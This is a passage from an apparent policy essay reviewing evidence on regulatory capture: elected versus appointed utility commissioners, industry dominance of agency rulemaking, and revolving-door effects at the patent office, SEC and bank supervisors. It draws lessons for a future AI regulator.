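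Studies of other industries have similar findings. Using data from 1985, Susan Smart found lower telephone rates in states with elected commissioners. In 1988, California voters passed Proposition 103, which made the state's insurance commissioner an elected official. Joseph Fields and two colleagues found that the market value of life insurers doing business there fell sharply afterwards. The measure's compulsory price cuts are less likely to explain this fall because they applied to other kinds of insurance, such as motor policies. But the fall reflects what investors expected an elected commissioner to do, rather than what the commissioner did, and investors may also have taken the vote as a sign that Californians had turned against insurers in general.

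### Why states choose one system or the other

All these comparisons share a problem because nobody assigned elections to states at random. A state with many dams may have cheap power and also prefer to elect its commissioners, and a researcher who ignores the dams will credit the low price to the elections.

States that elect their regulators differ from other states in ways that may also affect prices. Guerriero studied 49 states between 1970 and 1997 and found that those with more hydroelectric power were more likely to elect their regulators, while those where Republicans controlled both houses of the legislature were less likely to. He argues that states with cheap power worry less about attracting investment, so they are more willing to have regulators who are tough on the companies. Controlling for costs removes some of this bias, but not the part that comes from unmeasured differences.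 Besley cites a study that graded states by how strictly they regulated, in which every state with elected commissioners was classed as weakly regulated. A difference in prices might then be due to staffing or legal powers and have little to do with how commissioners were chosen.

Economists try to solve this with an instrumental variable, one that affects whether a state elects its regulators but has no other effect on prices. They then use only the differences in electoral systems that this variable explains. Guerriero has done this twice, with conflicting results.

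In *Dependent Controllers and Regulation Policies*, Guerriero (2006) found that electing the judges who review commissions' decisions significantly lowered electricity prices, while electing the regulators did not. Across 144 companies in 1996, industrial prices were about 21% lower where judges were elected. He attributes the difference to judges wanting to be remembered as fair and regulators hoping for a job in the industry. If that hope is strong enough, he argues, it hardly matters how regulators are selected.

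His 2009 version reverses the result for regulators. After he accounted for how states choose their systems, switching from appointed to elected regulators lowered prices by about 30%, and switching to elected judges lowered them by nearly 10%. He also found that elected regulators had the clearest effect on how much of a cost increase was passed on during the oil crises of 1970 to 1983, when they allowed only about a third as much of a rise in fuel costs to reach households as appointed regulators did.

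There is some reason to doubt the 30% figure. Guerriero's instruments are Republican control of the legislature and the share of neighbouring states that elect their regulators or judges, and both could affect prices directly. A Republican legislature may pass other laws that favour the companies, and neighbouring states often share a climate, fuel supplies and power lines. He reports that the instruments pass a standard statistical check, but the check mainly tests whether they give consistent estimates, and those estimates could all be biased in the same direction. The evidence as a whole leans towards lower household bills under elected regulators, but the estimated effect ranges from undetectable to almost a third of the price, depending on how researchers deal with selection.

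Appointing regulators doesn't keep electoral politics out entirely, either. Boylan (2018), in *Does Private Ownership Reduce Political Distortions?*, compared privately owned electricity companies, whose prices the states regulate, with companies owned by cities. Between 1990 and 2014, elections for governor affected the private companies' prices more than elections for governor or mayor affected the city-owned companies' prices. The results are consistent with politicians holding prices down before an election and letting them rise afterward. The effect was small, and more common in the states that political reporters had rated most corrupt. Voters' wishes therefore reach regulators through the governor even where commissioners aren't elected, which weakens the second premise. But this is the short-term pressure that insulation is meant to block, and consumers gain little if they pay less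 in an election year and more the year after.

### What lower prices cost

Lower electricity prices do not necessarily mean better regulation. Besley points out that a lower price may simply move money from shareholders to consumers, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight each group is given. In Peltzman's model, too, a regulator who depends on consumers' support sets a lower price. But a price can also be too low, because companies must pay for power lines and plants long before customers pay for using them.

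Economists call the resulting danger hold-up. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a power line that costs $2 million a year to run, and needs to earn $10 million a year to make the investment worthwhile. Once the line is built, the company can't undo the investment. If a regulator cut the line's yearly revenue to $3 million, the company would still be better off running it than shutting it down. Voters would enjoy the lower bills, but no company that expected this treatment would build the next line.

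This worry dates from the early years of utility regulation, when local politicians set the rates and the companies lobbied for state commissions to take over. Werner Troesken's history of the gas industry, which Besley cites, shows that gas companies considered state regulators more sympathetic to producers than local ones, and that this made it easier for towns to attract private capital. The episode fits a capture explanation, because the companies wanted the more distant regulator, but it also fits a public-interest explanation, because customers may have gained from the pipes that were built.

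Modern evidence on the drawbacks of electing regulators is more limited than the evidence on prices. John Formby and two colleagues found that companies in electing states had lower bond ratings between 1979 and 1983, which would make borrowing more expensive. Dino Falaschetti's results suggest that local telephone companies had less equipment in those states. Besley and Coate found more power cuts between 1984 and 1997 where voters elected the commissioners, but they treat this result as only suggestive. The difference might instead be due to storms, distances or the age of the network.

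Guerriero treats appointment as a partial solution to hold-up, in which companies underinvest because they fear that regulators will later deny them a return. Appointed regulators uncover less about a company's costs, so they leave it more profit, and the prospect of that profit encourages it to invest. By this reasoning, a commission that looks a little too generous to the industry may be doing what the state wanted when it chose to appoint commissioners. It would not count as captured under Carpenter and Moss's test, even though its decisions favour the companies.

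### Money and attention in commission elections

A separate ballot gives voters control only if they use it, and few people follow the race for utility commissioner, though the companies do. In 2019 Pinnacle West, the parent of Arizona's largest electricity company, disclosed that it had given $10.7 million in 2014 to political groups active in that year's elections, including the races for the commission that sets the company's rates. The commission candidates those groups favoured won. Pinnacle West had refused for years to say whether it was behind the spending, so Arizonans had voted without knowing that it had funded the groups.

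Arizona is the clearest example of Stigler's point that an industry can supply what candidates need. It also shows a weakness in the bundling model's assumption that a candidate who promises low prices will win once electricity is the only issue on the ballot. Voters have to know who the candidates are and what they would do, and when most people learn this from advertisements, whoever pays for the advertisements has an advantage. The disclosure is good evidence of intent, the hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's test for accusers to prove. It does not prove capture by their standard, because the same candidates might have won anyway in a state that usually elected Republicans.

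In November 2025, two Democrats who had promised to rein in the prices of Georgia Power, the state's main electricity company, defeated sitting members of Georgia's all-Republican utility commission. According to E&E News' *How Georgia supercharged sleepy utility board elections*, their supporters built the campaign on frustration with high power bills and raised record sums for it. Bills had become a prominent issue, and voters used the separate ballot for commissioners much as Besley and Coate would expect.

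Prices may not fall, because Republicans kept three of the five seats and new commissioners can't undo the cost of power stations the company has already built. Utilities in many states are also planning for rapid growth in demand from data centres, and commissions have to decide who pays if that demand turns out smaller than expected.

Nine of the ten states that elect utility regulators have a combined 15 commission seats on the ballot in autumn 2026. E&E News reports that Democratic strategists and environmental groups hope to repeat what worked in Georgia.

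Some states have moved towards appointment instead. The number that elected their commissioners fell from fourteen in 1960 to eleven in 1997. In 2020, according to S&P Global, New Mexico's voters approved an amendment that replaced five elected commissioners with three appointed by the governor. High utility bills seem to prompt calls for change under either system. In Alabama, a state House committee approved a bill to end commission elections, and its sponsor argued that appointed commissioners would have a chance to bring utility bills down. Besley and Coate found the reverse, and utility experts told News From The States that the evidence for the sponsor's claim was mixed at best.

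### Consumer advocates and revolving-door laws

States can also strengthen the consumers' side without electing regulators. Many fund a consumer advocate, an office whose lawyers and economists represent households at rate hearings. A single household would not hire an expert to dispute a company's cost estimates, because the expert would charge far more than the household could save. The advocate spreads that expense over all households and gives the commission a source of facts other than the company. It corresponds to a pressure group in Laffont and Tirole's model that gains when the company's true costs become known.

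Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014), in *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector*, linked these offices to decisions more favourable to consumers. However, the selection problem applies here too. In *Consumer Capture of Regulatory Institutions* (2006), Holburn and Vanden Bergh argue that pro-consumer legislators created advocates partly so that consumers would still be protected if those legislators lost power. States with an advocate may therefore have had stronger consumer politics to begin with, which may explain some of the advocate's apparent influence. Guerriero treated having an advocate as one of several signs that a state was good at uncovering companies' costs. His results for these signs as a group were mixed, although better supervision was associated with slightly lower prices overall.

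Even so, the advocate is a more promising model for other regulators than the elected commissioner. It doesn't depend on voters paying attention, it can serve an appointed commission as well as an elected one, and it supplies expertise, which a vote cannot. Its weakness is that the legislature funds it, so a company with allies there can try to get its budget cut.

Many states also try to slow the revolving door between utility commissions and industry with laws that make commissioners wait before they take a job with a company they regulated. The Los Angeles Times' *The revolving door at public utilities commissions* (2023) covered a Brown University study of commissioners' ties to industry, and its headline called the revolving door "alive and well".

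Revolving-door laws seem to affect careers more clearly than prices. Law and Long (2011), in *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners*, found that commissioners in states with such laws were less likely to move to private employers, but also had less expertise and served for shorter periods, the drawback Laffont and Tirole predicted. Guerriero found, if anything, higher prices in states with waiting periods, though the link was only sometimes statistically significant. He suggests that commissioners may favour the companies even more so that a delayed job offer isn't withdrawn. It is at least as likely that states pass these laws because industry influence is already a problem, in which case the high prices came first.

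Elections also change who becomes a commissioner. In records from all 50 states between 2000 and 2020, the most common route to a commission was earlier work in utility regulation, followed by elected office. Fewer commissioners came from the utility industry. Elected commissioners were much more likely than appointed ones to have had purely political careers, with no industry ties or regulatory training. They may therefore be less beholden to utilities but more dependent on them for information.

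### Bills that voters see and risks that they don't

Comparing elected and appointed commissioners tests only one part of insulation, the method of selection. The evidence on another part, length of term, goes against critics who treat insulation as a single quantity and would therefore expect longer terms to favor industry. Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, found that commissioners with longer terms opened more reviews of electricity prices and that households in their states paid less. Her explanation is that companies complain loudly about decisions they dislike, and a commissioner who will soon need a new job is more anxious to avoid that embarrassment than one with a long term.

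Electricity is also an unusually favourable case for voters. They see the price on a bill every month, and nearly all of them want it to be lower. When it rises, they know whom to blame, or can find out from a campaign like the one in Georgia. Their interest in cheap power also favours strict regulation of the company, so the first premise holds almost automatically here.

A small chance of a catastrophe has none of these features. If an AI regulator allows a dangerous model onto the market and nothing goes wrong for five years, voters see no sign of the risk they ran. If the regulator blocks the model, they may notice only that a useful product is late. Candidates for such an office would find it hard to show they had prevented anything, while AI companies, which already spend money on elections, could advertise the harm caused by delay.

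In the electricity business, unreliable supply is the closest thing to such a risk, because a company can save money on maintenance for years before the power fails. If Besley and Coate's figures on power cuts reflect what elected commissioners did, voters got visibly lower prices but a less reliable supply, which they noticed only when it failed.

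## Which interest groups insulated agencies listen to

In 2008 the political scientists Christopher Reenock and Brian Gerber examined whether insulating American state environmental agencies from politicians changes which groups get a hearing. These agencies regulate many risks that voters rarely see, so their officials have to learn about those risks from others. Companies, conservation groups, scientists and local governments all want to be heard, and no agency has time for all of them.

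Reenock and Gerber treat access as part of an exchange, in which a group offers information and officials give it their time. Where politicians can direct the agency, officials presumably have another reason to receive a group, since it could otherwise complain to a friendly legislator. The researchers tested their theory with data on how states designed their environmental agencies and a survey asking interest groups how much access they had. Groups reported less access to the more insulated agencies, but only if the information they supplied was less valuable.

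On one reading, this favours insulation, because a business association whose main asset is a friendly senator loses its meetings with the agency while a university toxicologist keeps hers. Congress seems to reward connections more than expertise. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, a study of federal lobbyists by Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, found that politicians from both parties listened to some experts. But connections earned lobbyists a more consistent premium than expertise did, and lobbyists followed the politicians they knew to new committees. If an insulated agency gives less weight to connections, insulation blocks some of industry's pressure, contrary to the third premise.

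The other reading favours the critics of insulation. Much of what a pollution regulator needs to know concerns the companies' own plants, which the companies know best. A residents' group that can report only a bad smell and coughing may lose its access along with the senator's friends, while the company keeps its access.

Reenock and Gerber's result fits both readings because it distinguishes groups by the quality of their information, not by which side they are on. It also relies on groups' own reports of their access, and officials can give a group access but ignore its advice. States did not insulate their agencies at random, either. As with consumer advocates, legislators may have wanted their policy to outlast them, so the insulated agencies may have had different aims from the start.

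### Too much information

Information dependence is a regulator's reliance on the firms it regulates for the facts and expertise it needs to judge them. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the harm comes from a fact that stays hidden. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) describes a regulator that receives more facts than it can process. Wagner uses "information capture" to mean using excessive information, and the cost of dealing with it, to gain control over a regulator's rules.

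American agencies usually make a rule by publishing a draft, inviting written comments from anyone, and then issuing a final version. The law obliges them to consider every comment but sets no limit on its length or quality. Wagner calls this "filter failure" and contrasts it with the appeal courts, which restrict the number of pages in a brief and even the size of its type. The trouble builds up as follows:

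1. Firms send data, memoranda and objections throughout the life of a rule, and can sue if they dislike the result.
2. Each addition makes the rule more expensive for everyone else to follow.
3. Groups that represent the public drop out, because they can't afford the experts and can't explain the dispute to their donors.
4. The agency loses the opponents who would have shown it which of the firms' points were weak.
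5. Its staff face a one-sided record and the threat of lawsuits mostly from one side, so they probably give way on some points.

This can happen even to officials who are determined to resist the firms, and even when the firms aren't trying to manipulate anyone. Carpenter and Moss wouldn't call the second case capture, because their definition requires intent, but the public may lose just as much.

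Stigler's point that each voter has too little at stake to study an issue applies here too. Pierce (2015), in *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research*, illustrates it with a hypothetical air quality rule that would bring $3 billion in benefits to 300 million people and cost ten firms $1 billion. Each person would gain only $10, while each firm would lose $100 million and could reasonably spend $10 million on lawyers and consultants. Officials would therefore hear mainly about the costs, even though the benefits are three times as large.

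Pierce argues that court decisions make this worse. An agency has to answer every well-supported criticism, which rewards firms for submitting detailed ones. Its final rule also can't depart far from its draft, so the agency settles the main issues before the public sees the draft. Insulation doesn't reduce these pressures, because none of them comes from elected politicians.

### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

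In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) traced these pressures through 90 rules on toxic air pollution that the federal Environmental Protection Agency issued between 1994 and 2009. They chose this agency partly because it has a reputation for resisting bribes, gifts and job offers, so any tilt towards industry would more likely come from the rulemaking process itself. Students coded the agency's logs of letters, calls and meetings, and then the changes it made to each draft rule.

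Before publishing each draft rule, the agency recorded an average of 84 informal contacts with industry, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. Formal requests for information produced another 86 written exchanges with industry. One company official described spending about nine months on a 300-page document that included a draft regulation, and submitting it before the agency had really begun work. Agency officials often welcomed such help. One said that rules written without it would be ridiculous "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating".

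After the agency published a draft, industry sent 81% of the comments and public interest groups sent 4%. More than half of the rules received no comments from public interest groups. Pierce reports that 83% of the changes the agency made in response to comments weakened the rule. This figure needs some caution because the coders counted changes without weighing their importance and assumed that every weakening change came from industry. Wagner and her colleagues also consider the possibility that an agency expecting pressure from industry might start with a stricter draft than it wants.

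The president can dismiss the head of the environmental agency at will, but this electoral accountability did not prevent the imbalance in the agency's contacts. Industry's share before a draft rule was published was about 95%, counting exchanges prompted by the agency's own requests. The financial regulators that wrote the Volcker rule, which bars banks from certain speculative investments, offer a rough comparison because they included the Federal Reserve, one of the most insulated bodies in American government. According to Pierce, officials held 450 meetings before publishing the draft of that rule, 93.1% of them with financial institutions or their representatives. The two subjects are too different to isolate the effect of insulation, but the similar shares suggest that something else explains most of the imbalance.

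### Whose comments change rules

Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001, and found that businesses, but not other commenters, influenced the final rules. Their influence grew as their share of the comments rose. This is stronger evidence of influence than a count of meetings, but it can't show whether businesses pressured agencies or honestly persuaded them.

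More recent work suggests that comments have less influence. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-funded groups. Love thinks agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court. A firm can therefore receive a lot of an agency's attention without getting the rule it wants.

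Politicians seem able both to restrain industry and to help it. Susan Webb Yackee's separate study of 40 rules, *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention, but presidential attention made no such difference. This gives critics of insulation some support, although Congress can watch an agency closely without being able to dismiss anyone in it.

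The White House also reviews many rules before agencies issue them, but independent commissions were long exempt from this review. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through it. They found that rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but they found no such effect when only public interest groups had. Firms therefore have one less chance to weaken a rule when the agency is exempt.

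### Comments on AI regulation

AI developers know more about their models than anyone else, so they might be expected to overwhelm regulators with evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. They kept 2,664 of 13,698 comments after removing those shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns, and files without readable text. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked its output against more than 100 documents they had marked up by hand.

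Businesses sent 709 of the comments, more than any other type of commenter, but comments of the same length from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations. The table gives the expected number of citations of each kind, where a business comment of the same length equals 1. Figures in brackets are too uncertain to distinguish from 1.

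| Commenter | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 8.2 | (1.6) | (1.2) | (1.5) |
| Governments | 5.6 | 3.4 | (2.8) | (1.6) |
| Civil society groups | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Trade associations | (1.1) | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between businesses and others in how often they cited their own work, though they had also expected businesses to do so more, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. Thirty-eight organisations, including universities, civil society groups and companies, produced about 55% of all self-citations. Of the businesses' own research that they cited, 64% had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

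Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. The word "alone" is important because the air-pollution rules suggest that firms do much of their persuading in private, before the comment period opens. The study also compared comments of equal length and left out supplementary attachments, which is sensible for studying how people argue but excludes some of the bulk that worries Wagner. It could not measure whether any of the evidence influenced a regulator, because many of the proposals have not led to a rule.

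Citations are also an imperfect measure because the most valuable information may have no source to cite. A regulator deciding which dangers a safety test should cover can learn much of what it needs from published research, and universities supply more of that than companies do. But to judge whether one unreleased model is safe, it needs the model's test results, details of its training, and a list of the failures its developer has already seen, which outsiders can't cite because they are unpublished.

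The implications of Reenock and Gerber's finding would therefore depend on the task. An insulated AI body that listened to whoever had the best information might hear a good deal from academics when writing general rules, but would hear mainly from the company that built the model when judging a particular one. The favourable reading of insulation is weakest for these individual judgements, because the best-informed party also has the most to gain from a lenient decision.

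### Staff who can check, and access to what they check

One obvious way to counter industry influence is to give the regulator its own technical staff and a legal right to examine models and test records, which some public testing bodies now do by agreement with developers. Each is of little use without the other. If a developer hands over 6,000 pages of test records and ten analysts can each check 30 pages a day, the review takes 20 working days. If the law allows only ten working days, the analysts have to rely on the developer's own summary for half of the pages. An agency with plenty of analysts but no right to the records could check only what the developer chose to send.

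The evidence for this counterweight is mostly indirect. None of these studies compares similar agencies with and without strong technical staff, and the environmental agency's experience is discouraging. It had its own engineers and could formally request information from firms, yet industry still dominated its rulemaking. The request letters also alerted firms that a rule was coming, while public interest groups received no such notice. The agency might still have done worse without its staff and its requests.

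Experts also need to be allowed to use their expertise. *U.S. Agency Experts in Shackles* (2023) argues that politicians and courts often constrain agency experts in ways likely to compromise their work, and that researchers know little about how many such constraints exist. Insulation could protect experts from constraints imposed by politicians, but not from those imposed by courts.

Wagner proposes several remedies for the imbalance between the parties. Courts could defer more to an agency's rule if a balanced range of groups had taken part in making it, and science panels could bring officials a wider range of concerns. She would also let agency experts work out early proposals free from lawsuits and interest groups, and have the dominant firms compete with each other. Competition might work for AI testing, since one frontier developer has the skill and the motive to find flaws in another's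 safety claims, but it would work less well on questions where all the developers want the same lenient answer.

Shutting firms out altogether would be a mistake, because the agency would lose information that only they have. Tai (2019) describes this as a trade-off between staying close to the public's view and getting better information, and proposes to "harness" industry's influence instead. The regulator starts with a rule that is deliberately too strict, so that firms have to produce evidence to get it relaxed. For AI, the starting rule might forbid releasing a model until its developer has shown that it is safe.

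It is hard to choose how much stricter than its goal a regulator should start. On a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, a regulator that wants 6 and expects developers to talk it down by 2 should start at 8. If they talk it down by 4, it ends up at 4. It can avoid that only if its staff can tell which of the developers' arguments are sound, so an agency that harnessed the industry would still have to pay for its own experts.

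## Bank, securities and patent officials who go on to work for industry

An agency that hires its own experts takes on a new risk, because companies often want to employ the people best able to check their claims. Laffont and Tirole listed the prospect of a job as one way to influence an agency, and insulating the agency from voters does little to reduce that influence. Evidence on the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates, is therefore relevant to the third premise.

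Economists disagree about whether the prospect of an industry job makes officials more lenient. *The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) describes two hypotheses. Under the "rent seeking" hypothesis, officials relax enforcement to please future employers. Under the "human capital" hypothesis, which other researchers call "regulatory schooling", they enforce more aggressively to build and display skills that employers will pay for.

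The hypotheses make opposite predictions. If officials trade leniency for jobs, those who later leave should be more lenient than colleagues who stay, especially toward the firms that hire them and in years when those firms are recruiting. If being tough makes officials more attractive to employers, the strictest enforcers should be the most likely to be hired, and departures should rise when enforcement is intense and firms most need people who understand it. An official could also be strict in general but lenient toward one firm she hopes to join. To detect that, a researcher has to know who made each decision, which firm it concerned, and where the official went afterwards.

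### Patent examiners and the law firms that hire them

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, assembled such data for the American patent office. The office sends each application to a small technical unit, which assigns it to one of its examiners more or less at random. The examiner decides whether to grant a patent and how much it will cover. A supervisor has to approve the decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a rubber stamp.

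Most inventors hire a law firm to handle the patent application, and these firms also recruit examiners. After two years an examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at $160,000. The examiner and the firm know each other's names because both appear on the cover page of every letter from the patent office.

Tabakovic and Wollmann used just over a million applications that the office decided between 2001 and 2016, of which it granted 63%. Public lists of licensed patent practitioners showed them which law firm each departing examiner had joined. In simplified form, their main comparison is:

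chance of a patent = examiner's usual rate + law firm's usual rate + effect of the year + b × (1 if this firm later hired this examiner, otherwise 0)

Including the examiner's usual grant rate accounts for some examiners being generous to everyone, and including the law firm's accounts for some firms filing stronger applications. The remaining effect, b, was between 8.5 and 11.9 percentage points, depending on the adjustments used. Firms thus won roughly 13% to 18% more patents from examiners they later hired.

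This could still be innocent. An examiner who happened to receive good applications from a firm might have come to admire it and applied for a job there. Three further results make that explanation unlikely:

- Examiners who later left were also lenient to law firms that never hired them but had offices in the same ZIP code as the firm that did. With full adjustments, the difference was 5 percentage points.
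- The effect for hiring firms averaged 7.4 points in years of weak private job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth.
- Examiners tended to take jobs near where they had studied, and those who later left granted more patents to firms near their old universities. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.

The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often than others, and citations are a common measure of an invention's quality. Examiners usually make an applicant narrow a patent before granting it, which adds about 65 words to its shortest independent claim. The increase was 11 to 14 words smaller when the applicant's law firm later hired the examiner.

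This is strong evidence that job prospects can bias decisions, and it meets two of Carpenter and Moss's three requirements, a benchmark and a shift away from it in the law firms' favour. It doesn't meet the third, which is to show that the firms set out to cause the shift. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that nobody needs to make a deal, since an examiner may just avoid annoying someone she will soon ask for a job.

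The patent office is not an insulated agency either, since it belongs to the Department of Commerce and the president can dismiss its director. That control did not prevent examiners from being lenient in thousands of small decisions that no politician was likely to read.

### Where toughness seems to pay

Evidence from the Securities and Exchange Commission suggests the opposite. deHaan and colleagues studied the trial lawyers who bring its civil suits over misleading company accounts. According to Treasury & Risk's *SEC’s Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012), an early version of the study covered 336 lawyers and suits from 1990 to 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the commission had tended to be more aggressive. They had been more likely to refer cases to the Justice Department or to name chief executives as defendants.

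The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts S.E.C* quotes an objection from Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group. He didn't dispute the findings, but pointed out that former employees contact the commission long before an investigation leads to a lawsuit. If an official drops a case early to please a former colleague, a sample of lawsuits won't include that case.

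Miller and Curry (2026) found the opposite pattern among federal prosecutors, who do similar work and often move to similar firms. Prosecutors who later left for private practice were more lenient to corporate defendants than those who stayed, most clearly in cases involving big law firms. Defence firms may value proven toughness, but evidently not every official who hopes to join one is tough as a result.

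*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studied bank regulators' job moves rather than their individual decisions, using more than 35,000 career histories from a professional networking site. Discussing the data in 2014, the economist John Cochrane noted that about 10% of the people in the sample moved between regulators and industry each year. More people moved in both directions when enforcement was intense. Lucca and colleagues favour the schooling hypothesis because, if banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, more regulators should leave in lax periods.

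But CVs don't record how an official treated any particular bank. The totals wouldn't reveal a supervisor who was lenient with one bank and then joined it, and evidence from the patent office shows that such favours can happen. Lucca and colleagues' evidence therefore counts against the idea that supervisors generally trade leniency for jobs, but it provides little information about individual favours.

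*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examined executives whom financial firms hired between 2001 and 2015. When a firm announced hiring a former regulator, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry. For a bank worth $10 billion, that would be $60 million, far more than the new executive's likely salary. Investors valued these hires, but the price rise doesn't show whether they valued the former regulators' expertise or their contacts.

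In the quarter after the hire, measures of the firm's risk fell and its risk management increased. The change was greatest when the recruit came from an agency that directly monitors financial firms' safety. This pattern fits better with hiring for expertise than with hiring for protection, because a firm that wanted protection from its supervisor would more likely have taken bigger risks. It doesn't show how the recruit had treated the firm before joining it.

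*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) extended this approach to 12,869 firms. More than half had at least one person in a top position who had worked for a federal executive agency. Firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left office within the past two years. Emery and Faccio think this reflects the recruit's knowledge, but the finding about contracts doesn't show that such appointments help firms escape rules.

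Some of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from the jobs themselves:

- **Discretion:** a patent examiner effectively decides alone, while the securities commissioners have to authorise a lawsuit and a bank examination is usually the work of a team.
- **Visibility:** other lawyers can watch how a government lawyer handles a trial. Hardly anyone except the applicant's law firm will notice that an examiner let a broad claim through.
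- **Employer:** a defence firm sells its ability to fight the commission, so it wants people who know how the commission fights. At a patent firm, the people deciding whom to hire may have applications on the examiner's desk.

No study has tested these explanations against each other. The results also differ because the patent study could link each decision to a particular employer. If the explanations are right, an AI evaluator whose findings stay confidential is in much the same position as the patent examiner, because only the developer would know how strict she had been. If the agency published her methods and results, other employers could also see good work, and she would have less to gain from being lenient.

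### The same banks under two supervisors

Another kind of study compares regulators that judge the same firms. State-chartered banks have both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The two take turns examining each bank every 12 or 18 months, depending on its size and condition, and rate it from 1 (soundest) to 5. The law fixes the rotation, so neither supervisor can choose the healthier banks.

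Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to measure leniency in examinations from 1996 to 2010. If federal examiners had supervised weaker banks, they would have given worse ratings without being any stricter. Comparing the same bank's ratings under both supervisors avoids this problem, since a bank's soundness doesn't depend on whose turn it is to examine it.

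Federal supervisors were much tougher than state supervisors, downgrading banks almost twice as often. State supervisors partly offset this by upgrading more often. The FDIC made 65% of the downgrades among banks whose supervision it shared with the states, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* Banks also reported worse loans and higher capital ratios under federal supervision.

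The states' leniency seems to have done some harm. Agarwal and colleagues found that the more lenient a bank's state supervisor was than its federal one, the more likely the bank was to get into severe trouble later. Whether banks later got into trouble is therefore a measure of good regulation that doesn't depend on what voters or banks wanted.

State officials disputed some of the data and complained that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system, one of the parties being compared. That is a fair reason to want an independent check, but it doesn't show that an error produced the gap.

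In a January 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues attributed some of the differences between states to capture by the local industry. In the 2013 version, they instead attributed the gap between federal and state supervisors to how much each cared about the local economy, and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption as the explanation, including supervisors' hope of a job in banking.

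Nearby voters and politicians might well share the concern for the local economy, because a bank with a bad rating may lend less to local businesses. If they do, public pressure makes supervision laxer, contrary to the first premise. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC were also the tougher supervisors despite their insulation. Neither depends on Congress's yearly budget vote, and fixed terms give their leaders some protection.

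The comparison can't isolate the effect of insulation, because the federal supervisors were also further away and had different resources. The FDIC also had reason to be strict because it has to pay depositors when a bank fails. A federal agency under the president's direct control might have been just as tough on a small bank in Iowa. The supervisor of nationally chartered banks, which is part of the Treasury, might have made a useful comparison, but it examines its banks by itself.

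Rotation between state and federal examiners can also act as a check. On a 12-month cycle, if a state examiner overlooks a problem at a bank, a federal examiner should have a chance to find it about a year later. But the state can reverse a federal downgrade of the bank's rating a year after that, and Agarwal and colleagues warned in 2012 that such inconsistency could delay corrections and impose costs on banks.

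Taking turns helps most when the two examiners have different reasons to be lenient, and would help much less if both hoped to work for the same firm. The patent office uses a related safeguard, random assignment, which stops examiners from picking out easy cases from firms they like. The leniency that Tabakovic and Wollmann found persisted despite random assignment because an examiner still had almost full control over the cases she received.

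### Outside jobs at insulated agencies

The broadest evidence on whether insulation and the revolving door are correlated comes from federal pay records. American law bars senior officials from contacting their former agency on anyone else's behalf for one year after they leave, and from advising foreign entities. The ban applies only to officials whose basic pay reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021). Officials can therefore avoid the ban by earning slightly less than the threshold.

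Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, searched nearly 22 million yearly pay records from 2004 to 2021 for officials who held their pay below the threshold. They estimated how many people at each agency would have earned each salary without the threshold, and found more people than expected just below it at 35 of 151 agencies. At those agencies, about 31% of the staff affected by the threshold were holding down their pay, and the marginal official gave up around $11,000 a year.

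Their model shows why such a sacrifice can make sense. Leaving out uncertainty about future pay, an official will give up this share of her salary to avoid the ban:

share of pay = (λ × θ × τ) ÷ (r − μ)

Here λ is the yearly chance of a private job offer, θ is the value of private pay relative to government pay, and τ is the share of later private earnings that the ban would cost her. The discount rate r measures how much less she values future money, and μ is the growth rate of her pay.

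Suppose she has a 10% chance of an offer each year, the private job pays 1.2 times her current salary, and the ban would reduce her later earnings by 4%. With a discount rate of 10% and pay growth of 4%, she would give up (0.10 × 1.2 × 0.04) ÷ 0.06, or 8%, of her salary. At the 2021 salary threshold, that is almost $14,000 a year.

The Securities and Exchange Commission provided a check, because its staff were largely exempt from the ban until 2014. Their salaries began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended. The people who held down their pay had earned more promotions and larger bonuses over their careers than comparable colleagues, but they accepted fewer promotions as they approached the threshold.

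The agencies with clustering were more insulated than the rest. They were more likely to issue rules without White House review, bring their own lawsuits and raise their own funds, and most had leaders with fixed terms. The Environmental Protection Agency, which the president controls more directly, showed no clustering.

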